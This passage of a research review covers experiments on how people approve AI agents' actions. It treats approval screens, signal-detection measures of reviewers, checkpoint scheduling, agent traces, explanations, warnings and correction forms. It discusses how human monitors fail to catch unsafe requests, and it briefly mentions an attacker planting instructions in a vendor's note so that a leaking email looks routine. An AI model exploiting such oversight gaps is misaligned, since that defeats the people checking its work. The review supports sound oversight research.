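| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Action-grounded prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The workload score comes from a six-item questionnaire, and a higher score means a more demanding task. Each approval percentage is out of 120 decisions.

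Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 when the ledger rearranged the log's contents. After adjusting for task, workflow length and trial order, Hossain and colleagues estimated the drop from log to ledger at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval running from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Because the interval includes zero, the ledger may have been no better than the log at stopping unsafe requests. They did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

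The evidence that the ledger saved time compared with the log is slightly stronger. Decisions were about 5.4 seconds faster with the ledger, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds. Even so, the ledger took twice as long as the conventional prompt, and reviewers found it much more demanding. At the median times, answering a hundred prompts a day would take 55 minutes with the ledger and 27 with the conventional prompt. The volunteers had little reason to hurry, since they had only 12 requests and no other work.

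The ledger also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, such as restricted data that passes through several files before reaching the attachment. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed to convey such a chain. The group is small, but these are the cases where reviewers most need the evidence put together for them.

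### Better judgment or more refusals

Reviewers with more information approved fewer unsafe requests, but they also approved fewer benign ones. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from refusing more requests overall rather than from better distinguishing unsafe requests from benign ones. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of these two effects.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise describes monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task. One can apply the theory to approvals by treating a denial as a report that something is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a work on language models as overseers, does this by counting rejecting an error as a hit and rejecting correct work as a false alarm. The hit rate H is then the catch rate, and the false-alarm rate F is the false refusal rate.

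The theory assumes that every request gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is bad. Bad requests give more on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer refuses whenever the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

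The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence from bad requests and from good ones, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer who refuses both equally often has a d′ of 0. The criterion, c, is the position of the reviewer's threshold for refusing, relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the reviewer needs a lot of evidence before refusing, and a negative c means they refuse readily.

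With the conventional prompt, reviewers refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests, or 45.0%, and 10 of 120 benign ones, or 8.3%. The z values are −0.126 and −1.383. Subtracting gives a d′ of 1.26, and half their sum with the sign reversed gives a c of 0.75. The same calculation for all four screens produces this table:

| Screen | Catch rate | False refusal rate | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
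| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Action-grounded prompt | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Reviewers with more information were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and also more willing to refuse. If reviewers with the conventional prompt's d′ of 1.26 had wrongly refused safe requests as often as the ledger's users did, they would have caught about 57% of unsafe requests. By this estimate, greater willingness to refuse accounts for 12 points of the 31-point rise in the catch rate, and better discrimination accounts for the other 19.

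The change in readiness (c) is more certain than the change in d′. If all 960 decisions were independent, the rise of 0.52 in d′ would have a standard error of about 0.28, making it barely distinguishable from chance. The fall of 0.57 in c would have a standard error of about 0.14. Decisions by the same person are not independent, so both estimates are less precise than this. Pooling the reviewers also hides differences between them, and the formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for good and bad requests.

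In one condition of Yan's experiment, 34 people without a professional software background approved or denied each of 18 actions by an assistant during a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the assistant's task. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and let through 94.1% of the actions that the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.81 and a c of about 0.66. They told the two kinds of action apart about as well as the ledger's users, but were almost as reluctant to refuse as people with the conventional prompt.

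The calculation depends on researchers and reviewers agreeing about which requests are bad. One of Yan's seven out-of-bounds actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants approved. Many of them may have been happy for the assistant to call. But in the condition with standing rules, participants approved 24 of 56 out-of-bounds actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

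Under these formulas, the d′ of Anthropic's testers depends heavily on their missing false refusal rate. If they wrongly refused 13.6% of harmless prompts, their d′ was 0 and they were guessing. If they refused 3%, the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users reject in real use, it was about 0.78. If they refused 1%, it was about 1.23, nearly the same as for the conventional prompt in the four-screen experiment. In that case, the testers could tell dangerous commands from safe ones about as well as the volunteers could, but caught far fewer dangerous ones because they were much more reluctant to refuse (c = 1.71).

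A designer would need to know why reviewers approve dangerous commands. If reviewers can't recognize them, the screen should show more detail. If they can but almost never refuse, more detail may only slow them down, and it would make more sense to change how often the agent asks for approval or what happens when reviewers deny a request.

### When bad requests are rare

Half of the requests in the four-screen experiment were malicious. In real use the share would be far lower, so the same error rates would produce more false refusals for each bad request stopped. Suppose 1 request in 100 is bad, and reviewers using the ledger still catch 75.8% of bad requests and refuse 14.2% of good ones. Out of 10,000 requests, they would stop 76 of the 100 bad ones and refuse about 1,400 good ones, or more than 18 for every bad one stopped. Few users would put up with that for long, so they would probably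 start refusing less.

Refusing less can be a sensible response. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that minimizes the total cost of errors:

best c = ln(good requests per bad request × cost of a false refusal ÷ cost of a miss) ÷ d′

If half the requests are bad and both errors are equally serious, the best c is 0. By that standard, reviewers in all four groups were too reluctant to refuse, and the ledger's users were closest to the ideal. If 1 request in 100 is bad and the errors are still equally serious, a reviewer with the ledger's d′ of 1.77 should raise c to about 2.6, and would then catch only 4% of bad requests. If, at that same rate, a miss is 99 times as serious as a false refusal, the best c returns to 0, and the reviewer would catch about 81% of bad requests while wrongly refusing 19% of good ones.

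The low catch rate Anthropic found could therefore come from people who read every command but thought a mistake in a test environment hardly mattered. It seems more likely that many people had stopped reading, but the catch rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Psychologists have studied rare targets mostly with images. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026), Caruso, Fox and colleagues describe experiments in which people missed about 10% of targets when targets were common and 30–40% when they were rare. Most of this difference comes from a change in people's criterion, meaning that they become less willing to report a target, although they can still tell targets from other items about as well as before. Radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices.

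Feedback seems to matter too. In several of the tasks that Caruso and colleagues review, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they were told after each answer whether they were right. Hearing repeatedly that "no target" was correct taught them to expect no target. A user who approves a safe command gets similar feedback when the task carries on normally, and they may see the same thing after approving a leak, because nothing on the screen looks broken. This comparison extrapolates from visual tasks, and the effect could be weaker or stronger for agent approvals.

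Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed data from students who classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous images, even though the researchers had told them the proportion. Taking the majority verdict of seven students made the miss rate slightly worse, because a majority vote amplifies whichever answer is more common. If each person is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is below p whenever p is under 50%.

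If three reviewers were as passive as Anthropic's testers, a majority vote would catch only about 5% of dangerous commands. Letting any one of them stop a command would raise the catch rate to about 35%, but it would also nearly triple the false refusal rate if that rate started low. Three people who share the same habits would probably do worse than these estimates.

Changing what reviewers expect may be more effective. Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment on a commercial labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in images with known answers and gave workers feedback on those. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when 50% of the feedback images showed them than when 20% did. An employer could try something similar by inserting fake dangerous requests among an agent's real ones and telling reviewers when they miss one. Reviewers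 would then refuse more safe requests as well, so the employer would have to measure both how often they miss dangerous requests and how often they refuse safe ones.

### How often to ask

Yan's results give little support to the idea that asking reviewers for approval less often makes them more careful, at least over a short session. When a model approved some of the assistant's actions automatically, participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18. Seven of the 10 were for out-of-bounds actions, which should have made refusing more natural. But participants blocked 53.9% of out-of-bounds actions, compared with 59.6% when they reviewed everything. The task took about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to set in.

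Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, ask which schedule of checks takes the least time. Their confirmations differ slightly from permission prompts, because the user judges whether the work so far is correct instead of authorizing a single action. In a preliminary study, they watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end. One participant said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

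The participants usually followed the same sequence. They confirmed whether the result looked right, and if it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid everything from that point. Zhou and colleagues turned this sequence into a formula for the expected time to finish a task. If the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check at step j, the time is:

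T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) · T*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) · [diagnose + correct + redo + T*(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. T* is the shortest expected time from a verified step to the end of the task if the system places all later checks optimally. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, the chance of no error is p to the power j − i. The chance that the first error comes at step m is the chance that the agent gets every step after i and before m right, then gets m wrong. Since there is always a check at the end, the system can work backwards from there to find the best position for every earlier check.

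One set of values from Zhou and colleagues' simulations shows how much time an extra check can save. An agent carries out 16 steps and gets each one right 91% of the time, so it completes all 16 without an error in only 22% of runs. Confirming takes the user 10 seconds, inspecting one step takes 3 seconds, and redoing one step takes the agent 10 seconds. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2, a user who checks only at the end spends 6 seconds finding it and then waits 150 seconds while the agent redoes 15 steps. With an extra check after step 4, the user still spends 6 seconds finding the mistake but waits only 30 seconds while the agent redoes three steps. The extra check takes 10 seconds and saves 120. If the mistake comes at step 16, the early check takes 10 seconds and saves only 12, because the user has four fewer steps to inspect at the end.

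The best schedule depends heavily on the agent's reliability. In the model of this 16-step task, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step if the agent gets 70% or fewer of the steps right. The number of checks falls quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the check at the end remains. Fewer checks are also better when confirming takes longer, and more are better when diagnosing or redoing takes longer.

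Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent at shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end, plus one trial without an error.

The model's schedule reduced the average completion time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The saving was 17.4% for shopping, 15.6% for the cooking game and 7.5% for image editing. As in the worked example, the saving depended on when the agent made its mistake. Completion time fell by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late. Participants spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer new steps to consider. Of the 48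 participants, 39 preferred the extra checks and 7 preferred a single check at the end.

The experiment didn't include a condition with a check after every step, or one with evenly spaced checks. Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this gap by simulating randomly timed checks. Their schedule was only slightly faster than the best random policy, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from having roughly the right number of checks.

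A bigger limitation is that the model assumes users notice an error whenever they check. Participants in the preliminary study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, even though finding errors was their whole task, and Anthropic's testers did far worse. Once a user approves a checkpoint, the model also treats all earlier steps as correct, so a user who missed an error and later notices that something is wrong starts looking after the step where it went wrong. The experiment measured time and preference, so it doesn't show whether extra checks help reviewers catch more errors or tire them out.

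The model also accounts only for time. This works for a shopping basket, which the agent can refill, but not for an email, which it can't unsend. If an agent handled the invoice job with 99% reliability at each step, the fastest schedule might put the only check at the end, after the auditor had received the raw rows. Zhou and colleagues propose that future versions include money and risk, and that high-stakes actions have mandatory checks however reliable the agent seems. For the invoice job, that would mean a check just before the agent sends the email, even if the user has already confirmed the earlier steps.

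## Experiments on what the reviewer sees before deciding

In Hossain and colleagues' comparison of four approval screens, reviewers caught more bad requests mainly because the fuller screens showed facts that the conventional prompt left out. The workflows in that study had at most 12 steps. An agent that browses the web for half an hour can take far more, so a designer has to condense them. The designer also has to decide whether to show an AI's recommendation, its reasons, a label naming the source of an output, or a warning that the AI makes mistakes.

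Researchers have varied each of these while keeping the reviewer's answer simple, usually a yes or no or a single grade. Only the first set of experiments below concerns agents. In the others, people grade, diagnose or screen applications with advice from an AI, so applying their results to agent approvals is an extrapolation.

### Traces of an agent's work

A trace is an agent's record of its plan, its actions and the pages it visited. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies on how people use traces to check Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

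In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the standard trace, which lists every action along with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended in a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred in six runs, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. The trace could also be wrong about what the agent had done. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

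Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of condensing it. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short written justification, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would bring no guests. It did not show the sequence of steps.

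| Display | Wrong answers recognized | Correct answers recognized | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But a sensible plan can still fail at one step, for example if the agent visits the right website and reads the wrong price, and a flowchart hides that kind of failure even though it shows the plan clearly.

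The ranking of the three displays is uncertain because each was tested on different tasks, and some tasks may have been easier. The specification display also took the most time, and participants using it went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Its advantage may therefore have come partly from prompting people to go back to the trace.

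For the last study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Reviewers could click a requirement or an assumption to go to the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the averages in the paper.

| | Standard trace | New interface |
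| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. By their cutoffs, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Participants caught errors faster with the new interface (g = −0.65), but the 95% interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true difference could be zero. Overall accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18), and all of the gain came from fewer false refusals, since the catch rate was 54% with both interfaces.

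More worryingly, participants who missed an error were more confident with the new interface than with the standard trace (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). With the standard trace, they were less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the correct ones, so an employer could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. That difference disappeared with the new interface. This comparison is based on only 11 missed errors in each condition, but it is a reason to measure confidence as well as accuracy before adopting a more polished display.

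The ticks are a plausible cause. The researchers wrote them by hand to match the agent's reasoning, so the screen showed a green tick even if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met. For the auditor's email, such a display could put a tick beside "summary totals only" because the agent had described the attachment as a summary. A tick based on the file's contents would be much more useful.

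The study may also understate how much the new interface helps. Participants could use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which would have narrowed the difference in results between the two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

### Recommendations and written reasons

Researchers from Harvard Business School and elsewhere tested whether an AI is easier to check when it explains itself (Lane, 2025, *The Narrative AI Advantage*). In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 proposals for a health competition. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

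*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the study published in August 2026 by the technology services company Okoone, gives the agreement figures. Evaluators who worked alone agreed with GPT-4 in 54% of cases. When they could see its recommendations, agreement rose to about 75%. If nobody moved away from GPT-4's view, nearly half of the verdicts that would have gone against it switched to agreement. Adding a rationale left agreement at roughly 75%.

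Evaluators did better, judged against a panel of four human experts, when they saw only GPT-4's recommendation than when they worked without it, but adding the rationale removed that improvement. The rationale did the most harm when GPT-4 recommended rejection. Evaluators who read a fluent argument against a proposal let through fewer weak proposals, but they also rejected substantially more that the panel considered worth advancing.

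This result is suggestive at best for agent approvals. The panel's opinion of an early-stage idea is a weaker standard than a known error. Rejection was also the cautious choice in the competition, since it committed nobody to anything. An agent asking to send an email is arguing for approval, which is the riskier choice. People may be harder to persuade into a risky approval than into a safe refusal, but they may also be easier to persuade if refusing stops their own work.

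Explanations seem to make little difference to how well people and AI perform together. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), found no significant effect. One reason may be that explanations take effort to use. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's answer to a reading question either by reading the passage or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. The two methods were equally hard, and people tended to accept the answer without using either.

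An explanation should therefore help most when checking it is much easier than doing the task. For example, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' specification display lists the agent's assumptions. One participant saw at once that the agent had chosen the most common of several dog breeds, which would have taken a lot of reading to find in the standard trace. A list of assumptions gives reviewers specific points to disagree with, unlike a rationale, which mostly gives them reasons to agree.

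### Labels and warnings

A designer can also label an output's source without changing the output. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested such a label on 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grading system. The grade was always wrong. It was either too harsh, for an exercise with four of five answers right that deserved 8, or too lenient, for one with a single right answer that deserved 2. A list beside the exercise marked each answer correct or incorrect, so the teachers could work out the fair grade by counting.

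The main measure was the distance between the teacher's final grade and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. In the harsh version, teachers were 1.38 points off on average when the label named a colleague and 1.58 when it named an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.38-point average under the colleague label. In the lenient version, the averages were 1.93 with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference well within what chance could produce.

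The label thus mattered in only one direction, and by about a third of a point. The larger problem was that teachers shown either label stayed well short of a grade they could have found by counting. Under both labels, they were further off when the grade they were shown was lenient than when it was harsh. Removing the word "AI" from the screen would have done little to fix these errors.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI grades stand because they saw the AI as competent and responsible. That explanation is shaky because teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both versions. They also gave those ratings after choosing a grade, so they could have been partly justifying a decision they had already made. Deference was strongest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the estimates for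 these groups overlap with those for the other teachers.

A warning might have more effect than a label. Vicente and Matute asked people to play the part of doctors and classify tissue samples as healthy or diseased by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong for 10 of them, which all had the same mix of colours, 60% of one and 40% of the other. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified the kind of sample that the AI had got wrong.

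| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors with AI on | Errors afterwards, AI off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (175 people) | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
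| 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Warnings appeared to help in the first two experiments, but the third, which repeated the second with an extra group, found no significant benefit while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy, but their first experiment only weakly supports this, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups didn't differ significantly. The evidence that a warning helps people after the AI is gone is also indirect. In the third experiment, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI, but the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly.

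People who worked alone got the samples in the last row of the table wrong 4% of the time, so the task was well within their ability. More than 80% of those who worked with the AI reported noticing errors, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 17%. They still followed many of its wrong recommendations, which is a clear case of automation bias. Participants varied widely, so the average probably combines many people who rarely followed the AI's errors with some who followed most of them.

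A general warning gives people information they can soon find out for themselves, and it doesn't identify which recommendations to doubt. The researchers didn't test a warning that does, such as "This system often misreads samples close to an even split." Small print under an agent's output stating that AI can make mistakes has the same limitation as a general warning.

### Asking for the reviewer's judgment first

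Vicente and Matute's unassisted group made far fewer errors than the groups that saw the AI's wrong recommendations. One remedy is to hide the AI's answer until reviewers have recorded their own. If the assisted groups had worked this way and matched the unassisted group's 4% error rate, their first answers would have disagreed with the AI on about 96% of the samples it got wrong. They might then have changed their minds, but the screen would have shown them the disagreement.

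In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways to interrupt quick agreement with an AI, which they called cognitive forcing functions. One design had people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another showed the suggestion only on request, and a third made people wait for it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when the suggestion and its explanation appeared from the start, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

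Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, went further and removed the AI's recommendation for some participants. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, shown alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group had the exploration tools but no recommendation, an arrangement the researchers call hypothesis-driven.

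Accuracy was about the same in all five groups, and so was d′, the measure of how well people told real themes from false ones. The groups differed in the criterion, c. A lower c means that people needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. Compared with the group without AI, c was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation, 0.34 lower with a recommendation and explanation, and 0.21 lower with a recommendation and exploration tools. In the hypothesis-driven group, the difference was 0.09, which could be due to chance.

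The baseline c was 1.16. For someone with a d′ of 1, lowering c by 0.34 would raise the share of real themes they spotted from about 25% to 37%, and the share of false themes they accepted from about 5% to 9%. If real and false themes were equally common, the best c would be 0, so the change would be an improvement. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but whether it does harm depends on how serious each kind of error is. In their example of forensic analysts looking for a suspect, more false matches could do great harm.

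Exploration tools had little effect on the criterion when a recommendation was also on the screen. This is discouraging for designs that keep the AI's answer in view and add reasons for and against it, which the Harvard study's researchers have proposed testing. However, withholding the recommendation slowed decisions, which took 48.5 seconds on average in the hypothesis-driven group and 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation, with no significant gain in accuracy. The participants were members of the public doing word puzzles. Those who knew more about the subject were better at spotting themes but no less affected by the recommendation.

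An approval prompt is harder to redesign in this way because the reviewer has to see the agent's proposal to judge it. A designer could instead have reviewers state what they expect before they see the proposal. For the auditor's email, the reviewer might type who should receive the file and what it should contain, then see the actual recipient and contents beside those answers. A reviewer who has typed "totals for each supplier" is more likely to notice a file of raw rows. Nobody would put up with this a hundred times a day, so it would suit only the few actions that are hard to reverse.

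### When people give the AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists read cases with and without an AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. They also treated the two as independent, even though an AI and a radiologist often react to the same features of an image.

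These mistakes can have opposite effects. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI has independent evidence that makes disease nine times as likely. The odds should become 9 to 4, a chance of 69%. A radiologist who gives the AI half the weight it should get multiplies the odds by only 3, the square root of 9, and arrives at 43%. But if the AI is mostly reacting to a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, its prediction might justify only doubling the odds, to 33%, so a radiologist who arrives at 43% has relied on the AI too much.

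The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) asked 1,400 professionals working in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a biased AI or one designed to be fair. It too reported that participants "largely ignored AI advice". Its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but participants' own biases still influenced them. In interviews, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

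The same reviewer can both reject good advice and fail to catch bad advice. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right, and a reviewer follows it 80% of the time whether or not it is right. The reviewer accepts 8 of the 10 wrong answers, which looks like over-reliance, and overturns 18 of the 90 right ones, which looks like under-reliance. The reviewer's score is 74 out of 100, compared with 90 for the AI alone. A warning that cut agreement to 60% for right and wrong answers alike would lower the score to 58. A reviewer who overturned 6 of the wrong answers and only 3 of the right ones would score 93, while agreeing with the AI more often than the first reviewer did.

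The experiments disagree partly because the researchers counted different things. Goulas and colleagues showed teachers only wrong grades, and Vicente and Matute focused on the samples that the AI got wrong, so both studies could find too much deference to the AI but could hardly find too little. Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists with an ideal use of predictions that were often good, so their study could show when radiologists underused good advice.

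Whether reviewers rely on AI too little or too much probably also depends on their situation. Under-reliance appears among professionals who have their own evidence and a settled way of judging it, such as radiologists and recruiters. Over-reliance appears when a recommendation arrives with the case and agreeing is less work than checking. It can also grow as the AI improves, as Aghion and Tirole's model would suggest. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* goes further with a model in which a very good system may lead to worse joint results than a mediocre one, and tests this in a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters.

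In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky report an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall and made less effort when a prediction was confident. Reviewers who do both don't get the full benefit of the AI or check it properly.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude from the radiology experiment that it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or the radiologist alone than to have the radiologist decide with the AI's help, unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in weighing the evidence. For agents, a similar division would let routine commands run without an approval prompt and send doubtful ones to a person. The software would have to identify the doubtful commands, and an attacker who plants instructions in a vendor's note will try to make the resulting email look routine.

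## Experiments on forms, corrections, defaults and restricted choices

When a system sends doubtful cases to a person, its designers must still decide how that person should answer. Researchers have varied what reviewers must type when they find an error, what is already filled in, which options they may choose from and whether they may change the AI's answer. Most of these experiments used tables, images or forecasts rather than an agent's actions.

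### A correction for every error

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 US crowdworkers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a report and one figure, which the participant marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

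The researchers varied three things, each in two versions, which gave eight groups. Some participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while others also had to type the right one. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether early impressions of the AI last. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and scored only the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right.

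People who had to type corrections marked fewer figures as incorrect. They accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Accuracy was 68% with required corrections and 66% without, but the difference was not significant after Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they spent.

With four wrong figures and three right ones, accuracy can rise by 2 points while the catch rate falls only if the false refusal rate falls further. If the catch rate fell by 3 points, for example, the false refusal rate must have fallen by almost 9. False refusals may have fallen because participants had to look for the right figure before they could type it. A participant who suspects an error, searches the table and arrives at the AI's figure again will drop the objection, but one who only has to tick "incorrect" may never find out that the AI was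 right.

With an agent's emails, though, one more leaked file usually does more harm than a few blocked messages, so requiring corrections would push reviewers toward the worse mistake.

Neither of the other two factors had a meaningful effect. People were not noticeably more careful after three wrong figures in a row, or more careless after three right ones. The bonus was a weak test of whether pay matters, because an average participant could expect only 7.5 pence from it, less than 4% of the basic payment. The result therefore provides little evidence about reviewers whose jobs depend on their accuracy.

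The strongest predictor of performance was participants' attitude to AI and automation, which the researchers measured but did not assign. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about it. Those with a less favourable view caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the correct ones. Participants who had skipped the survey performed much like the AI enthusiasts.

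More than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favours anyone inclined to refuse, so this result doesn't show employers that sceptics always make better reviewers. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors and wrongly refuses 25% of good outputs, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly refuses 15%. If four in seven outputs are wrong, the sceptic judges 75% of outputs correctly and the enthusiast 71%. If one in 20 is wrong, the sceptic's score stays at 75% but the enthusiast's rises to 84%. The sceptic is then the better choice only if missed errors are much more serious than false refusals.

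The kind of error affected detection rates much more than requiring corrections did. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke one of the task's definitions, even though those definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen. The file in the auditor's email contains this last kind of error, so printing "summary totals only" on the screen may not be enough if applying the rule takes some thought.

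### When one answer takes more work

Beck and colleagues took their hypothesis about corrections from survey research. Survey respondents learn that "yes" to a screening question brings follow-up questions, and some start answering "no" to avoid them. People tend to choose the answer that requires less work, without necessarily meaning to cheat.

A short calculation shows how strong the drift could be. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability p that a proposal is bad. Approving a bad proposal costs them M, refusing a good one costs F, the work of refusing costs e and the work of approving costs a. Approving then costs p·M + a on average, and refusing costs (1 − p)·F + e. A reviewer who wants to keep costs down should refuse when:

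p > (F + e − a) / (M + F)

Suppose the reviewer would give up 9 minutes of their own time to avoid a leak and 1 minute to avoid blocking a good email. If approving and refusing each take one click, they should refuse whenever the risk of a leak is above 10%. If refusing also means typing for a minute, they should refuse only above 20%, and if it takes 3 minutes, only above 40%. At 9 minutes, refusing is never worth it, even if the reviewer is certain the email would cause a leak.

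Whether reviewers refuse depends on how much the harm and the extra work matter to them personally. A leak may cost the company millions, but a contractor who will never hear about it may not be willing to spend even a minute preventing it. In that case, even a short form is enough to stop them from refusing. Like the unattractive fallback in Romer and Rosenthal's model, the extra work makes reviewers accept worse proposals.

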